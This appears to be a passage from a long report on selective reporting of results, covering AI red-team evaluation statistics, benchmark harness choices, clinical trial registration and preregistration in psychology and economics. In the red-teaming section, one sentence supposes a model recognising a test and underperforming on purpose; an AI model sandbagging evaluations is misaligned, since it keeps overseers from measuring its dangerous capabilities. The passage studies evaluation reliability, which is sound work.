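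Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends clean results against people who dismiss them entirely. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift a reader's belief between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. On a test of 520 prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5% over 1% by about 14. That is strong evidence, and the public test sets are large enough for fairly common kinds of harm. The same result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

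Kaur's other point matters more for the choice of configuration. The harm rate in the formula depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to elicit the harm, how they sampled the answers and what the grader counted as harmful. A grader that ignores borderline answers lowers the rate, and so does a weak set of prompts. With weak elicitation, even 30,000 trials without a harmful answer would put a tight limit only on how often the model gives harmful answers to people who make little effort to get them.

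More skilful testing can therefore provide more evidence than a larger test. If a team of testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows a real testing team's success rates with much accuracy. Testers who succeeded against every model would provide no information about which ones are dangerous.

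A reproducible harmful answer shows that a model can give one, but no number of harmless answers shows that it can't, because the next prompt might work. Harmless answers are even weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix that.

### Two setups, a declared range and the cost

ARC Prize has decided to keep reporting results from both the standard harness and the provider adapter, clearly labeled. This seems to be the best available remedy for comparing models. The standard harness keeps a developer from tuning only its own model, and the adapter shows how much a fair but minimal test leaves out. Readers who see 70.3% beside 100% can tell how much the score depends on the configuration.

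Somebody still has to choose the standard configuration. ARC Prize's minimal interface disadvantages models that rely on keeping their reasoning between requests, and a richer interface would suit some providers' models better than others'. A 2026 position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argues that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice between leading models does. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with this: switching to adapters raised the three models' scores by 16 to 48 points, while the models differed from one another by 31 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 with adapters. But this is one benchmark, and the adapter scores were near 100%, which left little room for the models to differ.

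Developers could also publish results across a range of configurations. ARC Prize's table of reasoning levels shows why this helps. The six adapter scores all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so it would matter little if ARC Prize had highlighted the best one. The standard scores vary so much that reporting only one would require explaining why it was chosen.

The developer has to fix the range before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it can pick a range in which its model looks good and call the result a robustness check, as in the imaginary paper with three models. Vaccaro's preregistration template requires researchers to list every variant in advance and report all of them.

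Testing a wide range of configurations can be very expensive. The twelve results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000, or about $30,000 each. At that price, testing all 1,440 configurations in the earlier example would cost $43 million. A developer could instead declare the full list, pick twenty configurations from it at random, and publish the average and spread of their scores. That would cost about $600,000, which is still too much for most academic groups but affordable for a leading developer. The same exercise would cost very little on a cheap question-and-answer benchmark.

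Reporting the cost beside each score is the easiest remedy to adopt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already plots score against cost per task. Readers can then see when a developer got its lead by using a huge reasoning budget or hundreds of attempts per problem. But cost doesn't reveal every favourable configuration. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000 and its 62.7% about $26,000, so a reader who treated high spending as the warning sign would have suspected the lower score rather than the higher one.

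The usual cost figure also leaves out the configurations a developer tried but didn't publish. A developer that tried fifteen configurations at $20,000 each and published one would report $20,000. If it had to disclose its total spending on the benchmark for that model, the figure would be $300,000. Some of that money would have gone on faults and abandoned runs, so a large total wouldn't prove that the developer chose the configuration for its score, but it would show readers that there were other results to ask about.

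For dangerous capabilities, the developer should report the highest score it obtained with any configuration rather than an average, because an attacker will use whichever configuration works. It should also report how hard it tried to get a higher score. Outsiders can't easily judge that effort, but they can compare it with the effort behind the scores the developer advertises. If a developer turns on retained reasoning and the maximum effort setting to score well on puzzle games, it should have to explain why it left them off when testing whether the model can help with weapons.

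## Clinical trials: checklists, registration and the duty to publish

Drug companies have a similar freedom to choose among results. A company can run several trials and publish the successful ones, or measure a dozen things in one trial and emphasize whichever improved. Medicine has three safeguards against this. They apply at different times, depend on different enforcers and have different weak points, though people often group them as "transparency".

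| Safeguard | What researchers must do | When | Who can enforce it | Easy ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT, a reporting checklist | Describe the trial fully in the paper, including any change of plan | At publication | Journals | Change the plan and don't mention it |
| Registration | Enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a public database | Before the first patient joins | Journals, and regulators for some trials | Register late, or describe the outcomes vaguely |
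| Duty to post results | Put the results in a public database, whatever they show | Within a year of completion | Regulators | Post nothing, or post a document without real results |

### How each safeguard works

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) dates from 1996, and by 2019, 585 journals endorsed it (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *COMPare*, 2019). Two of its items concern a trial's outcomes, which are the things it measures in patients, such as deaths or blood pressure. The paper must define the primary outcome (the main one, by which the trial is judged) and the secondary outcomes as the researchers originally planned them. Researchers may change the outcomes after the trial begins, but the paper must disclose any change and the reasons for it.

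Registration creates a public, dated record of the plan. A 1997 US law required a national registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which was running by 1999. Few researchers outside cancer medicine used it at first, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009). In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005.

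A registry entry gives a trial's purpose, design and planned outcomes, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions of edited entries. Outsiders can compare the entry with the eventual paper, or notice that no paper ever appeared. Registration therefore removes much of the uncertainty that lets companies hide bad results in Dye's model, but it doesn't reveal what the trial found.

The third safeguard is a legal duty to publish results. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains. The deadline is normally one year after the trial's completion, and it applies even if no journal wants the paper. The law covers trials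 of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not phase 1 trials (small early tests) or feasibility studies of devices. The Bennett Institute's compliance tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, treats the law as effectively in force only for trials whose results were due after January 2018.

### What outcome switching can gain

Suppose a researcher tests a drug that does nothing. Under the usual statistical test, the primary outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined had an average of twelve secondary outcomes. If all twelve were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant benefit would be 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. If the researcher is willing to present that outcome as the primary one without disclosing the switch, the chance of a false success rises about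 tenfold.

Outcomes in the same patients are usually correlated, so the real chance is lower. But researchers can also change the definition of an outcome while keeping its name. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of a single trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when a treatment has no effect, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value ranged from below 0.001, usually taken as very strong evidence of an effect, to 0.89, which is no evidence of one. Nobody accused the original researchers of picking a definition for its result, but they could have done so without changing the outcome's name.

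### Five journals and 58 letters

In autumn 2015, Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each of the 67 trials, they looked up the outcomes the researchers had set before it began. They used the trial's protocol, its detailed plan, if they could find one that predated the trial, and otherwise the registry. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

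They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Of the planned outcomes, 76% of the primary ones and only 55% of the secondary ones were correctly reported. The papers also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Researchers had declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

The 87% figure makes the reporting sound worse than it was, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to put a trial on the list. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome, which is much more serious. NEJM papers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, so readers could mostly trust the headline results, but 20 of the journal's 22 trials still had discrepancies.

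The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received, *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days, and the other two journals put all seven of theirs online. *NEJM* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected.

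The editors were right that a short paper can't report forty secondary outcomes, but CONSORT allows a paper to disclose changes to its outcomes in a sentence or an appendix. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and said so. The journals could also have done the checking, which took between one and seven hours per trial, very little compared with the years that researchers spend on one.

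CONSORT has had more success with other items, such as the diagram that accounts for every patient, which papers are now more likely to include. Reporting of outcome changes is no better elsewhere than in the five journals. Prieto and colleagues cite an analysis of 39 trials that met 51% of the CONSORT criteria on average. Only one of the 39 reported a change of outcomes and gave the reasons.

### How common switching is

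A 2015 systematic review pooled 27 studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Prieto and colleagues report that the median was 41% among the studies that looked specifically at outcomes registered in advance.

Newer estimates are similar. A 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles put the share with a primary-outcome discrepancy at about a third (95% confidence interval 29% to 37%). For secondary outcomes, the interval was 50% to 75%. These figures give no sign that switching became rarer, but the two reviews probably include some of the same old trials, so they could miss a recent improvement.

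Other studies give very different answers because they count different things. A study of 82 stroke trials found selective reporting in 88%, but it counted problems with any outcome. Researchers who examined 600 trials from Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence) could assess only 123, because they found no registry entry or protocol for the rest. They judged only 5% of those 123 to be at high risk of bias in the primary outcome. Researchers who leave a public plan may well be more careful, so the 5% is probably too low for trials in general.

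A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone chose the outcome for its result. A measuring device may break, or a regulator may ask for a different endpoint. The direction of the changes is better evidence. *Trial registration and selective outcome reporting in 585 clinical trials* (Riemer, Kranke and colleagues, 2021) examined trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. Of the 15 changes to primary outcomes that could be assessed for direction, twelve favoured a statistically significant result, two did not and one was unclear. Changes made for innocent reasons should not favour significance so often. The sample is small, but a larger study that Prieto and colleagues cite found the same pattern, with 54 of 82 assessable discrepancies favouring significance.

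### Late and vague registration

Registration can prevent this only if it happens before the results are known. A researcher who registers a finished trial can list whichever outcome succeeded as the planned one, and the entry will match the paper.

Many researchers register trials late. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials. They estimated that researchers had registered 53% of the trials, but only 20% before the trial started. About two thirds of registrations were late. Rates varied widely between fields, and the share of trials with any registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

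These figures give a rough estimate of how often registration worked as intended. If 20% of published trials were registered before they started, and 41% of such trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, then about 12% of published trials registered their primary outcome in advance and kept to it. The two percentages come from different samples, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

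Journals can increase registration by enforcing the editors' rule. In the journals that adopted it, Riemer and colleagues found that researchers had registered 24 of the 144 nausea trials published before adoption (17%) and 23 of the 30 published afterwards (77%). The share registered in advance rose from 4% to 37%. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway as registration became more common. Even after adoption, 19 of the 30 papers broke the rule because the researchers had registered late or not at all.

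A researcher can also register on time but commit to very little. If an entry promises only to measure "physical activity", for example, the researcher could later use a step counter, a questionnaire or a record of gym visits, after three weeks or three years. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, examined 136 registered trials of programmes to change health behaviour. Half were registered late. Of the 68 registered on time, 53 had published results, and only 16 of those matched their entries.

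Taylor and Gorman counted vagueness as a mismatch. In 19 of the 37 trials that failed, the entry didn't clearly define the primary outcome, and in 16 it didn't state how the researchers would measure it. Their failure rate of 70% is therefore not comparable with the 31% from the 2015 review. Still, vague entries defeat the purpose of registration. Journals review registered reports before the study starts, which gives someone a chance to object to a vague plan in time, but trial registries usually offer no such chance.

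Taylor and Gorman also argue that late registration may be worse than none. A registration number makes a paper look more credible, and most readers won't check the date.

### Did registration make positive results rarer?

The most striking evidence for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

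Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration explains much of the drop. Before 2000, researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful as the main result, but later researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main result, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

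The argument has an obvious gap, which Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. All 25 later trials had a registry entry before publication and none of the 30 earlier ones did. In this sample, the registered trials are exactly those published since 2000, so no statistical method can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became much more involved in designing and running its trials.

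Twelve of the later trials received their first funding in 1996 or earlier, before the law that created the registry, so most or all of them must have registered after they had started. Registering before publication may still have held the researchers to a plan, but the argument depends on their having committed to one before the trial began.

A rival explanation is that later trials used outcomes that were harder to improve. Many earlier trials measured blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without saving lives. Later trials more often counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. Sorting the primary outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables into these two groups gives a rough check, although a few could go in either group.

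| Trials published | Clinical events: trials with a benefit | Other measures: trials with a benefit | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 16 | 17 of 30 |
| 2000 or later | 1 of 21 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 25 |

The shift in the choice of outcome can't explain the drop, because the success rate fell from half to one in 21 even among trials that counted clinical events.

Deaths from any cause offer another check, because researchers can't easily redefine death. If outcome switching alone explained the decline in successful trials, about the same share of trials should have reduced total deaths in both periods. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the later trials. This suggests that the later treatments were less effective, or that better care had left less room for improvement. But the difference between the two periods is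 not statistically significant, and 11 of the earlier trials either didn't report deaths or were too small to detect a change.

The sample is also less varied than it looks. Ten of the 25 later trials came from four grants, and several tested hormone treatment for women, which failed repeatedly. Repeated failures of one treatment are weak evidence about the effect of registration.

A better test compares registered and unregistered trials from overlapping years. Rasmussen and colleagues did this for 25 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2005. The 54 papers from registered trials were about as likely to favour the new drug as the 83 from unregistered trials, although the researchers had expected registered trials to report fewer successes. After adjusting for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.08).

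In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the odds of success after 2000 were about 7% of the odds before. The cancer study rules out an effect anywhere near that size in its own field, but not a modest one. However, it included only drugs that had won approval, which had better prospects than most, and none of its registered trials was published before 2003. It again counted trials as registered if they were registered before publication, even if they had already started.

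Registration probably made some false successes harder to report, but how much it contributed to the fall in successes among the heart trials is unknown. Someone could measure this by comparing the original protocols of the 17 early successes with the published papers. If most of the papers reported the outcome that was originally planned, registration would have made little difference to the fall.

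### Missing results and a fine that nobody has paid

Registration also gave regulators a list of trials whose results should be public. According to FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably must post results by law have none on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some recipients had apparently posted no results, while others may not have completed the quality review by the National Library of Medicine, which runs the database.

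Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who work in this area, disagree. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, they blame most failures to report on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible, and in some cases the company no longer exists.

The dispute matters because accidental gaps only reduce the amount of evidence, whereas leaving out bad results makes the remaining evidence misleading. The 29.6% figure can't settle it, since nobody outside the sponsors knows what most of the missing results show. Both explanations could also be true of the same company, because it has more reason to keep someone in charge of publishing good results than bad ones, and the bad ones may then go unpublished through neglect.

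The FDA can punish sponsors that don't comply. It first sends a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor doesn't fix the violation within 30 days of the formal notice, the agency can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, as Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports. A further year's delay could cost the sponsor more than $3 million.

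In practice, the risk of enforcement is tiny. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 18 a year, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page still listed eight notices and no fines. The agency sent two more letters in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

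Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices (FDA 2024). The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Formal notices seem to get attention. The FDA's table includes a response letter for six of the eight notices, dated three to ten months later. That is much slower than the 30 days the law allows, but it suggests the agency might achieve a good deal just by sending more of them.

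Late posting is common even for successful drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The average time to public posting was longer than the one-year limit.

### When the posted results contain no results

Sponsors can also comply in form only, as some have in Europe. Under a law in force since 2022, they must post results on a European registry, CTIS, within 12 months of a trial's end. A study led by Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, examined the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 and late for 20. Bruckner writes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that they had made no substantive results public for the other 98.

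The researchers also found 47 documents uploaded as results that left out a primary outcome, the number of participants or both. For some trials, they could not tell whether any patients had taken part. The registry accepted any PDF, and apparently no regulator read them. A count of uploaded documents would therefore have overstated compliance.

In *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) promised email reminders, better monitoring and quarterly counts of trials with available results, but left enforcement to the member states. The counts will help only if someone checks the results being counted. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine reviews submissions, and TranspariMED notes that sponsors often need several rounds to meet basic standards.

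When sponsors do post proper results, readers can learn what the journal article left out. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 trials with results both on ClinicalTrials.gov and in a journal. The numbers of serious adverse events (such as deaths and hospital stays) differed in 38 of the trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov had the higher number in 33 of those.

### What the regulator's files reveal

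A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must submit the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials (the larger trials that test whether the drug works), including the failures. The agency's files are therefore close to a complete record, and researchers can compare them with the journals to see what doctors reading the journals missed.

In 2008, Erick Turner and co-workers compared FDA data with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the sponsors had left 23 of the trials unpublished. For every drug, the effect was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA data than in the journals. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, pointed out that about half the trials had succeeded according to the FDA's files, but nearly all the published papers claimed success. Some papers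 did so by emphasising a more favourable analysis.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). They called a trial transparently reported if the journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs met this standard. Among negative trials, the share that met it rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% (7 of 15) for the newer ones. The journals had exaggerated the older drugs' advantage over placebo by 0.10 standard deviations. They exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05, compared with a true effect of about 0.24.

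The averages hide large differences between drugs. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative, but journals published only the two positive ones. For vortioxetine, journals accurately reported all four negative trials.

Turner and colleagues also list the registry number of each registered trial, so readers can check how registered and unregistered negative trials fared.

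| Negative trials of the newer drugs | Accurately reported | Reported as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every registered trial that failed was published in a journal, while six of the seven unregistered failures were not. This is consistent with registration making a trial hard to hide, but five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, so the pattern may have more to do with that drug's developers, or with when they ran the trials, than with registration. Public knowledge that a trial exists puts pressure on the company to publish something, but not necessarily the result it planned to publish, as happened with the two registered trials that journals presented as positive.

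### What the safeguards achieved alone and together

CONSORT on its own has done little to stop outcome switching. Readers can't see that an outcome is missing without the original plan, which the checklist doesn't supply. Combined with advance registration, the checklist lets outsiders detect a switch and identify the rule it broke. But most of the 58 cases that Goldacre and colleagues reported weren't corrected.

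Registration has achieved more. Outsiders can now find thousands of overdue trials by searching a database, which would have been impossible in the 1990s. Registration has been much less effective at holding researchers to their planned outcomes, mainly because many register late or vaguely and few journals check. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that registration needs a requirement to report the results in full. The posting law adds a reporting requirement, and about 70% of the trials it covers have at least submitted something.

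Trials of the newer antidepressants are the best evidence that the safeguards reduce selective reporting when they operate together. The editors' rule and the US law arrived within two years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company can't easily keep quiet about a trial with hundreds of patients. Even after these changes, more than half of the negative trials were either missing from journals or misreported in them.

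Companies seem to comply better when the regulator demands something specific and has continuing power over them. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further trials. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from July 2026, describes research finding that companies had completed these trials for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and that the results of the vast majority were public. These companies have a product on the market and need the FDA's goodwill. The sponsor of an abandoned drug has much less to lose by ignoring a reminder, and is more likely to have bad results to hide.

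## Preregistration and registered reports in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists can choose which results to report, much as drug companies can, and they usually have no regulator. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, write that the problem became hard to ignore in psychology after a leading journal published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. The experiments used ordinary methods, so critics asked how many other psychology findings were just as spurious.

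The critics worried that researchers were trying several analyses and keeping one that reached statistical significance, a practice known as p-hacking. They also worried that researchers were finding patterns in the data and writing as if they had predicted them. Both practices become harder if researchers publish a dated plan first. Psychologists began posting such plans on a public website, the Open Science Framework, in 2012. A year later, the journal *Cortex* began to accept papers before their results existed.

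### Fixing the plan and removing the reward

Preregistration commits researchers to hypotheses, methods and an analysis before they run a study, but journal editors still see the result when deciding whether to publish. Researchers therefore benefit from a positive result, meaning one that supports the hypothesis. If the result is negative, they can leave the study unpublished. They can even preregister five studies and write up only the one with a positive result.

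For a registered report, researchers submit the introduction and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, such as a larger sample. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so the researchers no longer need a positive result to get published. According to *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a set of instructions that journals can adapt, the reviewers then check the completed study's hypotheses and procedures against the approved version.

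An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. An honest study finds an effect 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time when it is false. P-hacking raises these rates to 90% and 30%. Journals publish every registered report, whatever its result. Among other studies, they publish every positive result but only one in ten negative ones.

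| How researchers work | Positive share of published results | Share of published positives that are false |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, with p-hacking | 94% | 25% |
| Preregistration, followed exactly | 88% | 6% |
| Registered reports | 43% | 6% |

Preregistration removes most of the false findings here, but the share of published results that are positive barely falls because journals still reject negative ones. Someone comparing published papers might therefore wrongly conclude that preregistration had failed. Registered reports add the 52 negative results that journals would otherwise have rejected. This matters most when several teams test the same idea and readers need to know how many got negative results.

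### What the comparisons counted

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found the largest gap in positive results between registered reports and ordinary papers. It compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers picked at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis, the only one examined in each paper, in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

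Two other comparisons put registered reports and ordinary preregistered studies in the same group. Schäfer and Schwarz compared theirs with 900 papers from 90 randomly chosen psychology journals. Toth and colleagues compared their preregistered studies with unregistered ones from the same papers or journal issues. Both teams found fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but neither published a list of the studies, so nobody else can remove the registered reports and check how much of the gap remains.

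Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same works. The preregistered studies had all earned a prize or a journal's badge for preregistration, and none were registered reports. The two groups had almost exactly the same share of positive results. Effects were a little smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

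| Comparison | Preregistered group | Hypotheses counted | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | First in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | Main question of each paper | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All that were formally stated | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | No registered reports | All | 69% | 68% |

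The figures for ordinary papers range from 66% to 96%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Only comparisons within a row mean much.

The result in the last row is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points fewer positive results with preregistration to 7 points more, which rules out gaps like those in the other rows. But van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered papers, they took the first result for each planned hypothesis and skipped any hypothesis the paper never reported. For ordinary papers, they counted every result that was not a check or an exploratory test. Minor results are positive less often than main ones, so including them probably lowered the figure for ordinary papers, while skipping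 unreported hypotheses probably raised the figure for preregistered ones. These differences could easily have hidden a modest effect, which is what the invented example would predict.

Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in a newer comparison, *The Uptake of Preregistration*, which examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered papers and 56% of the rest. They call the effect negligible on a standard scale, but the hypothesis clearly failed in 28% of preregistered papers, compared with 15% of the rest.

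### Could the authors or the topics explain the gap?

Researchers choose whether to preregister. Scoggins and Robertson (2024), in *Measuring transparency in the social sciences*, estimated that only 5% of experiments in political science and international relations between 2010 and 2021 were preregistered. The researchers who preregistered may be more careful than their colleagues, and might have reported their failures anyway.

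Registered reports may also differ in topic. Their guidelines welcome replications, and a researcher who doubts a famous finding has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication if the finding fails to replicate. Hypotheses that people already doubt should fail more often than new ones that their proposers believe.

O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports still supported fewer hypotheses, and the two groups differed little in their authors' seniority, location or number. This makes it less likely that differences between authors explain the gap, although none of these measures shows how careful an author is.

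Statistical power also limits how much of the gap selection can explain. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. That chance is the usual target, and many psychology studies fall short of it. Better hypotheses therefore can't account for the last 16 points of the 96%. Differences in topic could in principle explain the other 36 points of the gap, but only if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers was true.

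A randomised trial would settle the matter, and Nosek (2022) proposed one in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*. The Center for Open Science is recruiting journals for randomised trials of a related format through *The Registered Revisions Project*. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the evidence in psychology, still describes that evidence as limited.

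### A registry that reviews the plans

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is a good test case because most scientists believe these abilities don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of sound studies should produce positive results, and any excess is due to error or selection.

The Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh has run a study registry since 2012. Researchers who register a study must specify their statistical tests, their rules for excluding data and what they would accept as evidence. The administrators review each plan and have asked for changes to almost every one. Once testing begins, nobody can alter or withdraw the plan. Wiseman and Watt found that registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies in the same journals supported 95 of 204, or 47%.

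They suggest that the review explains why this registry appears to work when ordinary preregistration did not in the matched comparison from 2023. That is plausible, but some of the gap may instead come from negative results that journals never published, which reviewing a plan does not change. The registry asks researchers to post their results even if no journal publishes them, and Wiseman and Watt counted those results, but their comparison group contains only published papers.

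The registry's record is also incomplete because 15 of its 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results. If those studies tested as many hypotheses as the others, the true success rate could be between 11% and 40%, and the lower end is more likely if failures take longer to be posted. Watt co-founded the registry, and the two researchers coded the outcomes themselves.

Evidence from an older scheme in the same field supports the same conclusion. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered reports. According to an earlier analysis that Wiseman and Watt cite, 8.4% of the findings in those papers were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers. The 8.4% rate is not far above the 5% that chance alone would produce.

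### Economics: registered trials with and without a plan

In psychology, preregistration normally includes an analysis plan. In economics, researchers can register a trial with little more than an outline, and attaching a detailed pre-analysis plan is optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study preregistration and pre-analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

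One of their methods compares the number of results just below the threshold for significance with the number just above it. A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Without any selection, the two numbers should be about equal. If researchers adjust their analyses until their results are significant, or journals reject papers whose results are not, more results will fall just above 1.96 than just below it.

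Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.65 for preregistered trials and 1.67 for the others. Among the preregistered trials, however, it was 1.38 for those with an analysis plan and 2.09 for those without. The share of results just above the 5% threshold was also about ten percentage points lower with a plan.

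Brodeur and colleagues conclude that preregistration makes research more credible only if it includes a plan. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They had not planned this part of the analysis, and the difference in results near the threshold disappeared at the 10% level. More seriously, trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results just above the 5% threshold than trials that were not preregistered. The pattern could mean that plans help, or that researchers who register a trial but skip the optional plan are less careful.

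Their definition of preregistration was also generous, since it included any trial registered before it ended. Only 29 of the 314 papers described trials registered before they started.

### What happens to the plan afterwards

Many pre-analysis plans leave important choices open. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (Ofosu and Posner, 2023) reviews 195 plans from economics and political science, most of them for field experiments. The test was whether two programmers, each working alone from the plan, would prepare the same data without asking questions. For the main outcomes, 77% of the plans met this standard. But in 44% of plans, it was unclear how many control variables the researchers would use. Only 25% explained how they would handle missing data, and only 8% how they would handle outliers.

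A plan can also list too many hypotheses. In the same sample, 8% of plans listed more than fifty. A researcher with such a plan could report only the five that were supported, and every hypothesis in the paper would still have been preregistered.

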